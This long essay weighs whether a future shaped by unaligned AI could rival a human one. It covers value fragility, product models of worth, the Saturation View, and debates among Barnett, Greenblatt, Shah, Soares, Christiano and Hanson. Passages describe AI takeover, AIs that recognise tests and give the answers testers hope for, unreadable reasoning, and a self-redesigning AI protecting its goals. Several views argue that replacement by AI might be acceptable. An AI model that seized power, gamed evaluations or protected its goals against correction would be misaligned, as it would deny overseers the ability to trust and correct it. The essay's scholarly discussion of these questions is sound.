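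Some evidence suggests that a model's starting character matters, and some that it can change. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning users, and the models began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming. The narrow training had apparently changed their whole character. The Beam researchers found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helped predict its behaviour afterwards, but that the training could dramatically change how often a habit appeared. They could forecast which bad habits a given reward would encourage, and used these forecasts to suppress needless formatting and overuse of templates. It isn't clear that the same method would work on a final goal, which is much harder to observe than formatting.

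Character can also pass from one generation of models to the next. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* explains that developers train new models partly on text that older ones wrote, including text about what the model is. New models also learn from what people say about AI online. In some experiments, models trained on predictions of AI misbehaviour then misbehaved, although later training removed most of the effect. A superintelligence descended from today's models might therefore inherit something from their personas, and something from decades of stories about AIs that turn everything into paperclips.

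### Systems that can change themselves

Today's models don't decide how developers will train them next. A superintelligence might, and it would then protect whatever final goals it had at the time. The outcome therefore depends on which tendencies guide an AI's behavior when it first becomes able to do this, and they may not be the ones that appear most often. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can be considerate in ordinary chat but think about its grader when it works on long technical tasks. If redesigning its successor is a long technical task, the considerate persona may have little influence on the result, even if it is the only one millions of users have seen.

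Training beyond the human examples may also weaken a model's human habits. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) examined why models' written reasoning sometimes becomes strange or seemingly nonsensical. He proved that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers permits this drift without limit, whereas fine-tuning on examples does not. In his experiments, the drift arose when models learned to solve kinds of problems that pretraining had not prepared them for. He also proved that limiting the drift limits the reward a model can expect to earn.

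Koller studied models' language rather than their goals, and a model could reason in gibberish about humane goals. But his result fits Byrnes's expectation that human influence will weaken as machines develop further on their own, and unreadable reasoning makes that change harder to observe. Behavioural tests are also becoming less reliable. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected some alignment test results. A system clever enough to redesign itself would probably recognise most experiments meant to reveal its goals, and could give the answer its testers hoped for.

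## Whether losing one human value would lose most of the future's worth

Training on human writing might give a superintelligence some human values but not others. It might have curiosity but no sympathy, or want everyone to be happy without caring whether their lives differed from one another. The worth of a future it shaped would depend on whether the values it has can make up for the ones it lacks.

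### The fragility argument

Yudkowsky thinks they often can't. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. His argument has roughly three premises:

1. Human value has several dimensions, such as happiness, variety, consciousness and contact with reality.
2. More than one of these is critical, meaning that a future without it would be worth almost nothing, however well it did on the rest.
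3. Goals that an AI doesn't inherit from humans in detail will almost certainly leave out something critical.

Yudkowsky supports the second premise with examples. One mind has nearly every human value but lacks boredom, so it finds a single perfect experience and replays it forever, across all the space it can reach. In another version, an AI builds civilisations of minds that live through the same exciting moment again and again. A second mind wants the right feelings but doesn't care whether they are true, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible.

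*In Praise of Boredom* suggests a short list of values, headed by sympathy, boredom and consciousness, where losing any one would lose most of the future's expected value. He doesn't claim that every dimension is critical, and he adds that people might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these few. This makes the third premise less secure, because an AI might need to resemble humans in only a few ways. But the resemblance would have to be close. A machine that tired of one shade of colour but never of one game would lack the desire for new lessons that he means by boredom.

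Yudkowsky's main reason for the third premise is that valuable things appear because something that values them acts to create them. If nothing with power wants variety, he sees no reason to expect any. By-products, such as the science a paperclip maximiser would do, are an exception, but they last only while they are useful.

In a reply that Carlsmith quotes, Katja Grace says human faces could be called fragile in the same way as human values, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet image generators almost never leave out the nose. A system that learns human values from examples might likewise get each one slightly wrong without dropping any. This is a good objection to Yudkowsky's cases, which all remove something entirely. But a face generator only has to produce typical faces, while a superintelligence would search for whatever scored highest by its own standards, and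 that might be far from typical.

### Adding the parts or multiplying them

Suppose the worth of a future has five parts, say joy, variety, knowledge, friendship and freedom, each with a score from 0 to 1. Two simple ways to combine the scores are

average = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₅) ÷ 5

product = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × *x*₃ × *x*₄ × *x*₅.

| Future | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All five parts at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
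| Four parts at 0.8 and one at 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Four parts at 1 and one at 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

If a future's worth is the sum of how well it does on each human value, an AI that lost one value and did fairly well on the others would still create a good future. If it is the product, that future would be worthless. Multiplying also makes small errors matter when there are many values. Five values at 0.98 each give a product of 0.90, but fifty give 0.36, so even the slight, evenly spread errors that Grace expects could remove most of the future's worth.

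Neither model quite matches Yudkowsky's claim. The product makes every part critical, so losing humour would be as bad as losing consciousness. A mixed model fits him better:

worth = consciousness × variety × average of everything else.

If "everything else" has three equal parts and humour is one of them, a future that lacks only humour scores 0.67, while one without variety scores 0.

If the replayed moment's variety score is 0, a universe full of perfect moments is worth exactly as much as a universe full of paperclips. Carlsmith dislikes the idea of people living in machines that feed them pleasant experiences, but he would still give up a lot to have a universe of bliss instead of paperclips. Anyone who agrees has to give the replayed moment a variety score above zero or let joy count for something by itself. Choosing a score of 0.1 instead of 0.01 changes the answer tenfold, and nobody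 knows how to measure the score.

### How few futures come close to the best

In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) uses the product model to argue that even futures in which humans stay in charge may fall far short of what was possible. He and Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote the essay that contains the model, measure a future's worth by comparing it with a gamble. A future is worth half as much as the best feasible one if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best one and extinction.

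They then imagine that a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others scores 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of them scores only 0.48. One low factor can make the product low even when the others are high. For example, six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

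MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a flawed future to a person whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression. That person's wellbeing may be closer to the median than to that of the luckiest people. Its inhabitants might not notice anything wrong with a flawed future. They might own digital minds, ban the most valuable experiences, or fill space with people who are happy and free but identical.

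They call a moral view "fussy" if it counts very few of the likely futures as even half as good as the best, and "easygoing" if it counts many. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy. Suppose, for example, that value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Even a society that spread to all of them would have to put most of its resources to very nearly the best use to achieve most of that value.

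Putting a ceiling on value helps less than one might expect. Suppose good things and bad things have separate ceilings of the same height, and one flourishing solar system gets halfway to the ceiling on good. Then one solar system's worth of misery gets halfway to the ceiling on bad. That much misery would take away half the value of a civilisation across 10²² stars, even if the civilisation was perfect everywhere else.

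A nearly ideal future is much easier to reach if one subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. But then adding one happy solar system to a future with millions of galaxies of misery, and just enough happy galaxies to cancel them out, would turn it from worthless to nearly ideal. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this hard to accept.

They acknowledge that their own conclusion is hard to accept too. It implies that a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. Someone who is more confident that such a future would be wonderful than that the model is right could reasonably reject the model. The model also assumes, for simplicity, that its factors are independent.

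Even if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, people might still reach it by aiming for it. Very few ways of shaping metal make a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers try to build them. Similarly, a superintelligence trying to find out what is valuable might reach that range, while one with a different aim would reach it only by luck.

### Why a neglected value may fall to zero

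An AI that doesn't care about beauty may leave the world less beautiful than it found it. Neth explains why in *Against Proxy Optimization*, drawing on a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. If beauty takes resources that the AI could spend on something it wants, the AI will keep moving those resources until beauty is as low as it can go.

In Neth's example, a world contains an amount *x* of happiness and *y* of beauty. Neither can be negative, and resources limit them so that

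2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20.

If worth is happiness plus beauty, the best world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An AI that maximises happiness alone produces about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is 64% of the best total. If worth were happiness times beauty instead, the AI's world would be worth nothing.

If worth is a sum, the effect also depends on the starting point: the AI makes things worse if the world began with 3 of each feature, but better if it began with 2 of each. Neth also stresses that the damage depends on how low the neglected feature can fall, so a law or physical limit that protected some beauty would reduce the loss.

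An AI could also care about everything people care about but give those things the wrong weights. If the AI in Neth's example counted happiness nine times as heavily as beauty, it would choose 4.17 units of happiness and 1 of beauty. Their sum would be 78% of the highest possible sum, but their product would be only 38% of the highest possible product.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that wrong weights can be much worse than this. In the worst case, an AI that values every attribute people value will choose the outcome people like least among those where no attribute could increase without another decreasing. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a plainer account of the same research, gives the example of an AI that buys ingredients for a restaurant. The AI cares about the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, but might still sacrifice satisfaction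 completely to serve more meals.

These theorems show that such goals exist and could pass certain tests of alignment, but not that training is likely to produce them. The researchers admit that some of their examples are unnatural. If we estimate the likelihood by assuming that simpler goals are more probable, the result depends on the language used to describe the goals, because that language determines which goals count as simple. A suitable choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe as high or as low as one likes.

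### Whether other humans would do any better

Carlsmith separates several claims that people tend to conflate when they call value fragile. One is that if two agents have slightly different values, a future that one of them optimises very hard will be worth little to the other. Another is that people who start with slightly different values will still disagree after reflection. Either claim could be true without the other. If both are true, you should expect to find little value in your neighbour's ideal future.

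A forecast also needs the claims that whoever controls the future will optimise it that hard and that dividing power among many agents wouldn't help. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* is similarly precise about amounts. It distinguishes the claim that every wrong goal becomes dangerous with enough optimisation from the claim that some particular amount of optimisation makes every wrong goal dangerous.

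Carlsmith doubts that slightly different versions of one person would usually disagree after reflection. He also sees exceptions to the claim about outcomes. An agent that wants at least one paperclip has a goal much like a paperclip maximiser's, but it can satisfy that goal and leave the galaxy alone. A sympathetic agent is another exception, because it will make room for what others want.

The usual argument for fragility is that two standards can rank ordinary situations the same way but extreme ones very differently. A powerful agent searches the extremes, so the outcome it finds best by one standard may be no better than a random one by the other. Carlsmith points out that this argument also applies to humans. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, agree with negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering, about most everyday questions.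 But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree about which kind of pleasure is best, and each might consider galaxies filled with the other's preferred kind a waste.

Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy for the future to repeat the best experiences forever. *Value is Fragile* implies that these friends are hardly better than paperclip maximisers.

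The argument also applies to our descendants, who will grow up in circumstances nobody can foresee and may come to value things we don't. It even applies to your future self, whose values may shift after a book or a love affair. Taken to its conclusion, it implies that you should trust nobody with the future except yourself as you are today. Neither Yudkowsky nor Carlsmith believes this, but anyone who rejects it needs a reason why differences between people's values are harmless, such as that people would agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls that a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. If someone does defend it, the same reason might apply to some AIs, particularly those that learned their values from human writing.

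### Whether the parts come as a set

MacAskill and Moorhouse's five factors are independent, so a future that does well on one is no more likely to do well on another. If the five scores were instead always equal, with the shared score still equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, their average product would rise from 0.03 to 0.17. The chance of a product above 0.5 would rise from under 0.1% to about 13%.

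Real values are probably somewhere in between. Freedom, competence and a dislike of repetition may all have helped our ancestors to keep their options open, so a mind that faced similar problems might develop all three. Language models also seem to acquire traits in groups, as they did when Betley and colleagues trained them to write insecure code.

That experiment also shows that linked values can all be lost together. When the five scores always match, the chance of a nearly worthless future, with a product below 0.001, rises from 18% to 25%. So if human values come as a set, partial success is less likely, and both very good and very bad futures are more likely.

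### Whether value saturates

Fragility matters less if people's values need only modest resources. If one galaxy could provide 99% of everything people want, an AI could turn all the others into paperclips and people would lose only 1% of what they want. Carlsmith notes that some people hope human selfishness will saturate in this way, so that people will act on kinder motives when deciding what to do with the rest of the universe. He asks whether developers could make an AI's values saturate too.

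Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which MacAskill wrote after working on the idea with Christian Tarsney, proposes a different kind of saturation. A good experience adds less to the world if many similar ones already exist, and the total that one kind of experience can add has a limit. A simple formula with this shape is

value of *n* copies = *n* ÷ (*n* + 1,000).

One copy is worth about 0.001 and two are worth almost exactly twice as much, but a billion are worth just under 1. A billion experiences spread evenly over a million very different kinds would be worth 500,000 in total. On this view, the replayed moment is better than nothing, but it achieves only a tiny fraction of what the same resources could have.

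MacAskill accepts, in *The saturation view some responses*, that this would make the best futures a very narrow target. Even a joyful and diverse human civilisation could miss most of the possible value if it contained no minds like those of AIs or aliens. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that variety is critical, but it doesn't fit well with his insistence that the future must inherit human values in detail, because conscious machines with strange pleasures might supply kinds of value that humans never would.

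### Whether repetition is as bad as it seems

The case for the Saturation View rests largely on intuition. Forethought asks readers to imagine living for an extraordinarily long time, either having a wide range of wonderful experiences or repeating the single best one over and over. They would never feel bored either way. MacAskill thinks most people would choose variety. If variety matters within a life, he argues, it should matter at least somewhat across lives.

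One reader of his follow-up disagreed, saying that with no memory of having had either before, they would choose an amazing experience over a slightly less amazing one every time. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that changing a universe of identical, perfect lives into a varied one makes some people's lives worse and no one's better. MacAskill replies that a varied universe can be better as a whole, even if no one in it benefits from the variety.

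Intuitions may be especially unreliable at this scale. Everyone who has judged repetition gets bored and lives in a world where doing the same thing forever means failing to learn. In a universe of identical happy people, each would have one wonderful life, and only an imagined visitor travelling from star to star would experience the repetition. MacAskill considers the possibility that people dislike uniformity only because variety is useful or because it is a hedge against being wrong about what matters, but the identical universe still seems worse to him. He also reports that some people think it would be the best possible future.

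*The Saturation View* may also have drawbacks for people who worry mainly about suffering. *The reified referent* warns that valuing variety could push a civilisation towards a wider range of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and away from stability and calm.

People who agree on all the facts can therefore rate Yudkowsky's example very differently. If the replayed moment is the best use of resources, someone who simply adds up happiness will rate a universe full of it as close to perfect, while someone who accepts the Saturation View will rate it close to zero.

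## Whether a future run by unaligned AI could be as good as a human one

How much would be lost if AI replaced humanity depends on what humans would have done with the future. MacAskill groups misaligned AI takeover with human extinction as a route to a future worth roughly nothing. If he is right, takeover would lose nearly all the value of a human future. But if humans would have wasted most of their opportunities and AI would use its own well, the loss could be small, or takeover could even be a gain.

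Let *v*, the value share, be the worth of a future after takeover as a fraction of the best future humans could have reached. Let *h* be the worth of the future humans would really make, measured in the same way. Then

loss from takeover = *h* − *v*.

If an AI successor produced a future worth 3% of the best possible one, that would look like a disaster compared with an ideal human civilisation. But if humans were only going to reach 4%, the loss would be one percentage point.

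### The future humans would really make

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), which contains MacAskill and Moorhouse's product model, gives several reasons to expect a low *h*. One is that many moral views count today's world as a catastrophe. Cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, environmentalists to the loss of species, and many religious people to the spread of atheism.

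Wealth wouldn't settle these disputes. Today it rarely matters which theory of wellbeing is right, because money, health and education help people on all of them. The theories will have very different implications once technology makes it possible to design new kinds of mind. If only pleasant experience matters, a civilisation of a hundred billion happy, free and peaceful people may be wasting resources that could have supported machines in constant bliss. But a civilisation that built those machines instead would have missed nearly everything of value if knowledge and friendship matter too.

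In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) guesses that a future that followed a compromise among reasonable moral views would be worth less than a tenth of one that followed the right values. The blogger expects that nobody will guide the future if humans simply stay in charge, and guesses that such a future would be worth less than a tenth of the compromise. Together, these guesses put *h* below 1%. Someone who thinks a free and happy civilisation is already close to ideal will reject them.

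Human control could also mean control by one person. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) compares an AI that seizes the world with a person who uses AI to do it, and leans towards the view that the AI would be less bad. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, while AI developers try to reward only good behaviour. A person willing to seize the world is also likely to be unusually ruthless, and might be vengeful or sadistic.

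But an AI that takes over is also atypical. Suppose we score agents on how good their values are, and the scores for humans and AIs each follow a bell curve. Humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 2. If only agents that score below −1 seize power, the AIs that do so average about −2.1 and the humans about −1.5, so the AIs that take over are worse even though AIs are better on average.

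Forethought thinks this calculation is too pessimistic, because whether an AI seizes power depends more on its willingness to obey and respect rules than on how good its long-term goals are. Training could fail to instill that willingness and still give the AI partly good goals. But Forethought also expects future AIs to learn mostly from automatically graded tasks, which reward drives such as using resources well and keeping a project on schedule. An AI with such drives that controlled a galaxy might do little with it that people would value. In the online discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter recalled that he and others had earlier considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

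### Who loses what

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that people who worry about AI often confuse extinction with replacement. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave an empty universe, while an unaligned AI would probably go on to build a civilisation. Whether that civilisation would make up at all for the loss of humanity depends on what you care about.

Suppose you are a total utilitarian and the reachable universe could support 10³⁰ good lives. The deaths of eight billion people would then be less than one part in 10²⁰ of what is at stake, so your judgment of a future run by unaligned AI would depend almost entirely on whether the machines used the universe's resources to support good lives or to make paperclips.

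Someone who values the human species as such will have lost it whether or not the AIs that replace it have interesting goals. Barnett calls this view human species preservationism. He rejects it partly because it discriminates by species, and partly because of the sacrifices it allows, such as delaying a cure for ageing by a century and letting billions of people die to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. *Why I am not a successionist* defends the preference for one's own kind without claiming that only biological humans have value. Its author prefers family members to strangers with similar traits, and sees preferring humans to AIs as the same sort of preference.

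Other people care mainly about those who are alive now or will be soon. For them, as for the species preservationist, an AI's goals matter only if they affect whether humans survive and how well they live.

The middle columns of the table give Barnett's verdicts.

| What you care about | Work on aligning AI | Delaying advanced AI | A successor's goals for the galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Unclear, perhaps neutral | Unclear | Nearly decisive |
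| The human species | Clearly good | Clearly good if AI threatens the species at all | Matter little |
| People alive now or soon | Clearly good | Probably bad if the risk of extinction is below one in three | Matter little |

The figure of one in three comes from the economist Chad Jones. In his models, large risks can be acceptable if AI would greatly extend people's lives. For example, someone who expects to live 40 more years, but would live 60 more if AI went well, could accept a one-in-three risk of death without lowering their life expectancy, since 2/3 × 60 = 40. A larger gain would justify a larger risk. The acceptable risk in his models is much smaller if AI would only make people richer, at least if extra wealth soon stops making them much better off. Barnett also accepts that a brief delay could be worthwhile if it made AI much safer, though he doubts that it would.

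### Barnett's case for unaligned AI

A total utilitarian might still favour aligned AI because aligned AIs might be more likely to be conscious, or more likely to want to create happy minds. Barnett finds both reasons weak.

If octopuses are conscious, as many people think, then consciousness has arisen more than once, because their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Most theories of consciousness also describe it as a kind of information processing, which machines could share. Developers would probably build aligned and unaligned AIs in much the same way, so Barnett sees no reason for only the aligned ones to be conscious. A conscious AI could enjoy pursuing an arbitrary goal. Barnett imagines a civilisation of paperclip makers who feel real satisfaction at every paperclip, and he thinks their desire is no less worthy than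 a person's desire for a luxury watch.

Barnett doubts that humans would do much better than unaligned AI at creating happy minds on purpose. Few people are total utilitarians. Birth rates are falling, and people breed animals mostly to eat them. Many would rather preserve a wilderness than cover it with data centres full of contented AIs. An AI that had learned about welfare from human writing might lack this reluctance to create happy minds. Barnett thinks there is a more than 30% chance that alignment work does harm by total utilitarian standards.

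### Value that somebody aims at

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that nearly all the value in a future would come from agents who were trying to create value. Minds run to do economic work might happen to enjoy themselves, but agents who wanted good lives to exist could design minds for that purpose and produce far more welfare with the same computing power.

Suppose purpose-built minds are 1,000 times as efficient at producing welfare. A civilisation that spends 1% of its resources on them gets 10 units of value from them and about 1 unit from the other 99%. The comparison then depends mostly on which civilisation would have more agents who aimed at good lives and how much those agents would control, and very little on whether the ordinary workers are happy.

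Barnett replied that an AI that makes itself ecstatic adds as much welfare as one that makes somebody else ecstatic. Greenblatt answered that selfish agents have no reason to multiply, and that ten billion people enjoying themselves would be a very inefficient use of a galaxy. He also expects AIs trained by current methods to want particular outcomes in the world, not experiences for themselves.

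This last point counts against the contented paperclip makers. If they want only paperclips, they should replace themselves with unfeeling machinery as soon as it can make paperclips more efficiently. Their happiness would last only if they also wanted it for its own sake, or if unfeeling machinery could never be more efficient.

Greenblatt guessed that the future would be worth 5 to 20 times less to him if other humans controlled it, and 20 to 100 times less if unaligned AIs did. If his own ideal is the best future, a human-run future has 5% to 20% of the best future's value (*h*), and one run by unaligned AIs has 1% to 5% (*v*). He therefore expects both to fall far short of the best, with the human one probably ahead. He thinks people would agree more with one another as they became wiser, and would agree less with AIs than with other people. Barnett asked what made humans so special that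 Greenblatt would trust their reflection and not a machine's.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered a similar question with a toy model. Suppose a million different sets of values would fit with human moral concepts, and humans hold 1,000 of them, including yours. An AI that served humanity as a whole would give your values a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI draws some number *S* of the million at random. Yours are among them with probability *S*/1,000,000, and they then get a weight of 1/*S*, so their expected weight is

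*S*/1,000,000 × 1/*S* = 1/1,000,000.

The aligned AI gives your values 1,000 times as much weight as the unaligned one does. Barnett pointed out that each new human generation also draws new values, and that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. Shah replied that he shares much more background with future humans than with an AI. The size of the advantage depends on assuming that the unaligned AI's values are drawn at random. Training on human writing should make values that people hold more likely, although nobody knows by how much.

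Shah also applied a reversal test to Barnett's arguments, asking whether the opposite of each would be just as plausible. An AI might lack the human intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism, but it could as easily lack the intuitions that support it, and a mind with neither wouldn't be utilitarian. AIs might care more than people do about reproducing, but they might also care less, since most people have at least one child.

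Shah suspects that some humans become utilitarians because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy. An animal's brain has to learn while it acts, and pain helps it learn. An AI's training is separate from its thinking. The training process adjusts the network from outside, and the network may never receive the reward as an input, so it might have no use for anything like pain. Barnett suggested that empathy may matter less than Shah thought, because explicit utilitarianism seems, anecdotally, to be more common among autistic people, who he said share others' emotions less. Shah wasn't confident that a pattern among humans would hold for AIs.

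The reversal test succeeds against Barnett's claim that AIs might be more utilitarian than people. It doesn't refute his argument from shared training data, but that argument is a reason to expect AIs to be like humans, not better than them.

Part of the dispute was about which AIs Barnett meant. He was picturing systems that companies had trained to be agreeable, and that differed from their owners as employees differ from employers. Shah said he might well agree about those, since they sounded like the products of fairly successful alignment. Such AIs probably wouldn't seize power, so Barnett's case is stronger for a future in which agreeable AIs gradually come to do everything than for one that begins with a takeover.

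### Strange successors and where they come from

In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares answers the common charge that people who fear unaligned AI are prejudiced in favour of biological creatures. He would welcome strange artificial minds and their strange fun, but he doesn't expect them by default. The *Cosmopolitan value* entry gives much the same answer.

In one of Soares's parables, humans among the stars meet the drones of an Ant Queen. The drones say they would love to kill the humans and lay eggs in their corpses, but the humans are too strong, so they would like to trade instead. The humans ask whether it isn't natural for sentient beings to respect one another, and the drones reply that only humans feel that way. Soares argues that the wish for every kind of mind to flourish is a human value, even though it is about others, and that an AI won't share this wish just because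 the wish is generous and broad.

In Soares's other parable, an engineer is relieved that an AI's goals won't be simple. The AI takes over, burns everyone for fuel and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows. The shows are extremely complex, since no two puppets ever say the same thing, but nobody is watching. The AI never had feelings, and it took itself apart long ago to free resources for more shows. Soares thinks this future would be worth nothing, even though it would pass a test for variety.

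Soares says he is stating his position more than arguing for it. The parables show that an intelligent being needn't be generous, but they don't show that training will fail to make an AI generous. One commenter suggested that humans became generous because cooperation was useful among many rivals, so training AIs together might make them generous too.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano complained that the parables don't engage with what people like Hanson believe. As he roughly described it, their view is that humans and AIs will probably want different things, and humans may reasonably prefer to get their way, but they shouldn't sacrifice anything for it or keep AIs as slaves for ever. People today benefit because earlier generations failed to fix their own values in place. This view doesn't rely on intelligence making everyone nice, but it does assume that our successors would be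 worth making room for, and Christiano himself isn't confident of that. He once wrote that people who think of AIs as humanity's children could just as accurately think of them as corporations, and imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of profit.

### Whether an AI would spare people

Christiano mainly objected to the claim that an unaligned AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all for their atoms. He thinks a takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he doesn't think total indifference is the likely reason.

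Humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, give a little weight to what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures can do nothing in return. Christiano estimates that humanity would devote well over a millionth of its resources to this. He argues that to be confident an AI would kill everyone out of indifference, you must be confident that it would devote less than about a trillionth of its own. Minds seem to have many loosely connected preferences, and even a tiny preference for respecting what humans want would be enough for an AI to spare them.

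If an AI reached 10²² stars, a trillionth of them would be ten billion stars, far more than humanity would need to live well. The danger would be greatest at the start, when the AI had only the Earth and its surroundings. Christiano agrees that war or very fast industrial growth could kill billions then.

Soares replied that there are many ways to satisfy a weak creature's preferences, and that most of them would go badly. An AI might grant people wishes that only the wisest could survive. He doubted that even humans care about weaker creatures in the required way. He thought that if they met a young alien species, they would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than give it what it wanted. Christiano thought this underrated ordinary decency. In his view, most people would stop and try something else if they saw that the aliens hated their help, even without a complete theory of alien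 wellbeing.

Another commenter worried that an AI with a trace of kindness could just as easily have a trace of cruelty. The commenter would rather such an AI killed everyone than kept people alive to satisfy both. Christiano accepted that an AI might care about humans in ways that people would hate.

Even if Christiano is right, we can infer almost nothing from his argument about how good the wider future would be. An AI that used a trillionth of its resources to give humanity a pleasant home could use the rest on things of little value. A species preservationist might be fairly content with that outcome, but a total utilitarian would consider it hardly better than human extinction.

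### How far human values would drift anyway

The future that humans would actually create also depends on what their descendants come to value. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Frank Lantz, paraphrases a debate about this between Hanson and Katja Grace. Hanson argued that human attitudes to family, work, religion and much else have changed enormously and will keep changing with or without AI. He suspects that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future.

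Grace replied that some underlying values have stayed the same, such as enjoying life. She wouldn't mind if she stopped liking broccoli, but she wants there to be food that she likes. Hanson asked where this stops. Someone might accept the loss of a favourite song if people still liked hip hop, or the loss of hip hop if they still liked music, or the loss of music if they still enjoyed something difficult and expressive. He knows of no principle for choosing a level of generality. Grace thought the principle was simply that you have a reason to preserve whatever you do value.

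Hanson expects AIs to inherit human concerns because companies will model them on us. He thinks they will sincerely carry on the old argument between Plato and Aristotle. He considers the paperclip maximiser a caricature that no competitive process would favour. He is more afraid that, to prevent change, humanity will keep its descendants under control and never leave the solar system.

In a later conversation, Zvi Mowshowitz told Hanson that he would be mostly content with a galactic civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC. Hanson listed things about the present that many ancient people would have hated, such as disrespect for elders and neglect of their gods. Mowshowitz thought most of these people would still have found much to like about the present, and he attributed this to features that biological humans share.

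If he is right, past drift in values is weak evidence about AI, because all of it happened among creatures with nearly the same bodies and feelings. But Hanson's argument does lower *h* because, as Carlsmith also noted, our descendants may have values foreign to ours, though perhaps less foreign than an AI's.

### Accepting replacement on conditions

Some people would welcome a successor to humanity if it was good enough. At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* also describes Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur who says AI development should aim to create a "worthy successor" to humankind. The article quotes the technologist Jaron Lanier, who thinks that few people hold such beliefs but that those few have great influence. *The Memetics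 of AI Successionism* suggests that these ideas will spread because they relieve the distress of thinking about AI risk, which may explain their appeal but doesn't show whether they are true.

Writers set different standards for a "worthy" successor to humanity. The British astronomer Martin Rees thinks humanity may be a stepping stone to minds that design their own successors. Faggella, in *Martin Rees*, summarises him as holding that the real tragedy would be to waste the chance of a far more diverse future, and that humans should step aside if the machines are conscious. Scott Alexander asks for more in *Should The Future Be Human?*. He wants successors to be conscious, to exist as separate individuals rather than one hive mind, and to care about things like art and philosophy.

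Even then, Alexander wouldn't accept replacement by force. If a fleet of conscious, cultured aliens came to kill everyone and take the Earth, he expects even Page would want humans to fight back. He thinks this is no more bigoted than a Native American wanting English colonists not to wipe out their people. He adds that the AIs he would willingly hand the future to won't appear by default.

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans have absolute value and should be preserved, but suggest that if something like a virus were about to destroy humanity, a successor could pass that value on. A critic replied that an AI that was designed as a tool and wiped people out while pursuing a badly chosen goal would probably lack the qualities such a successor needs.

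Bentham's Bulldog gives the most detailed conditions for handing humanity's biggest decisions to AIs. Humans should first have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. The AIs should be good at moral philosophy, willing to change their values for good reasons but otherwise consistent in what they want, and intelligent enough for the decisions they will make. They should also have proved themselves on something smaller, such as running a company. Humans might keep nearby space for themselves and let the AIs direct the rest. Faggella, in *Joe Carlsmith*, presents a milder alternative, in which the successor is a wiser civilisation that uses AI.

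An AI that seized power would fail several of these tests, so most of these writers could think a machine future might be better than a human one and still want to prevent a takeover. One of Barnett's commenters argued that if AIs turn out to deserve the future, humans who are still in control can give it to them later. Barnett objected that waiting isn't neutral, because the people alive today will die and leave the choice to others, whose values may be no better than an AI's. This makes waiting less valuable, but it still lets humans learn something about the AIs before they choose, while a takeover would remove the choice.

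### A civilisation that feels nothing

A civilisation of machines could explore, argue, compose and change its mind, and satisfy every test of rich goals, without any of the machines feeling anything. If only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, that civilisation would be worth the same as a universe of paperclips. If what matters is that agents get what they want, it might be worth a great deal, and Barnett notes that a preference utilitarian need not care much whether the agents are conscious. Someone who also values knowledge and beauty must decide whether they count when nobody experiences them.

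Grace raised the problem with Hanson by imagining a process that only makes a number in a ledger go up. Hanson suggested adding a cheap module to every AI to give it experiences. He thought customers would pay at least 5% more for assistants and cooks that had them. Grace wasn't sure conscious joy could be added so cheaply, and she suspected people might prefer a cook who felt nothing. Hanson also said nobody will ever find physical proof of consciousness. If he is right, customers who paid extra couldn't check whether their AI had experiences.

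Alexander hopes that anything clever enough to outcompete humans will be conscious, but he isn't confident. In humans, consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and today's AIs have nothing like them.

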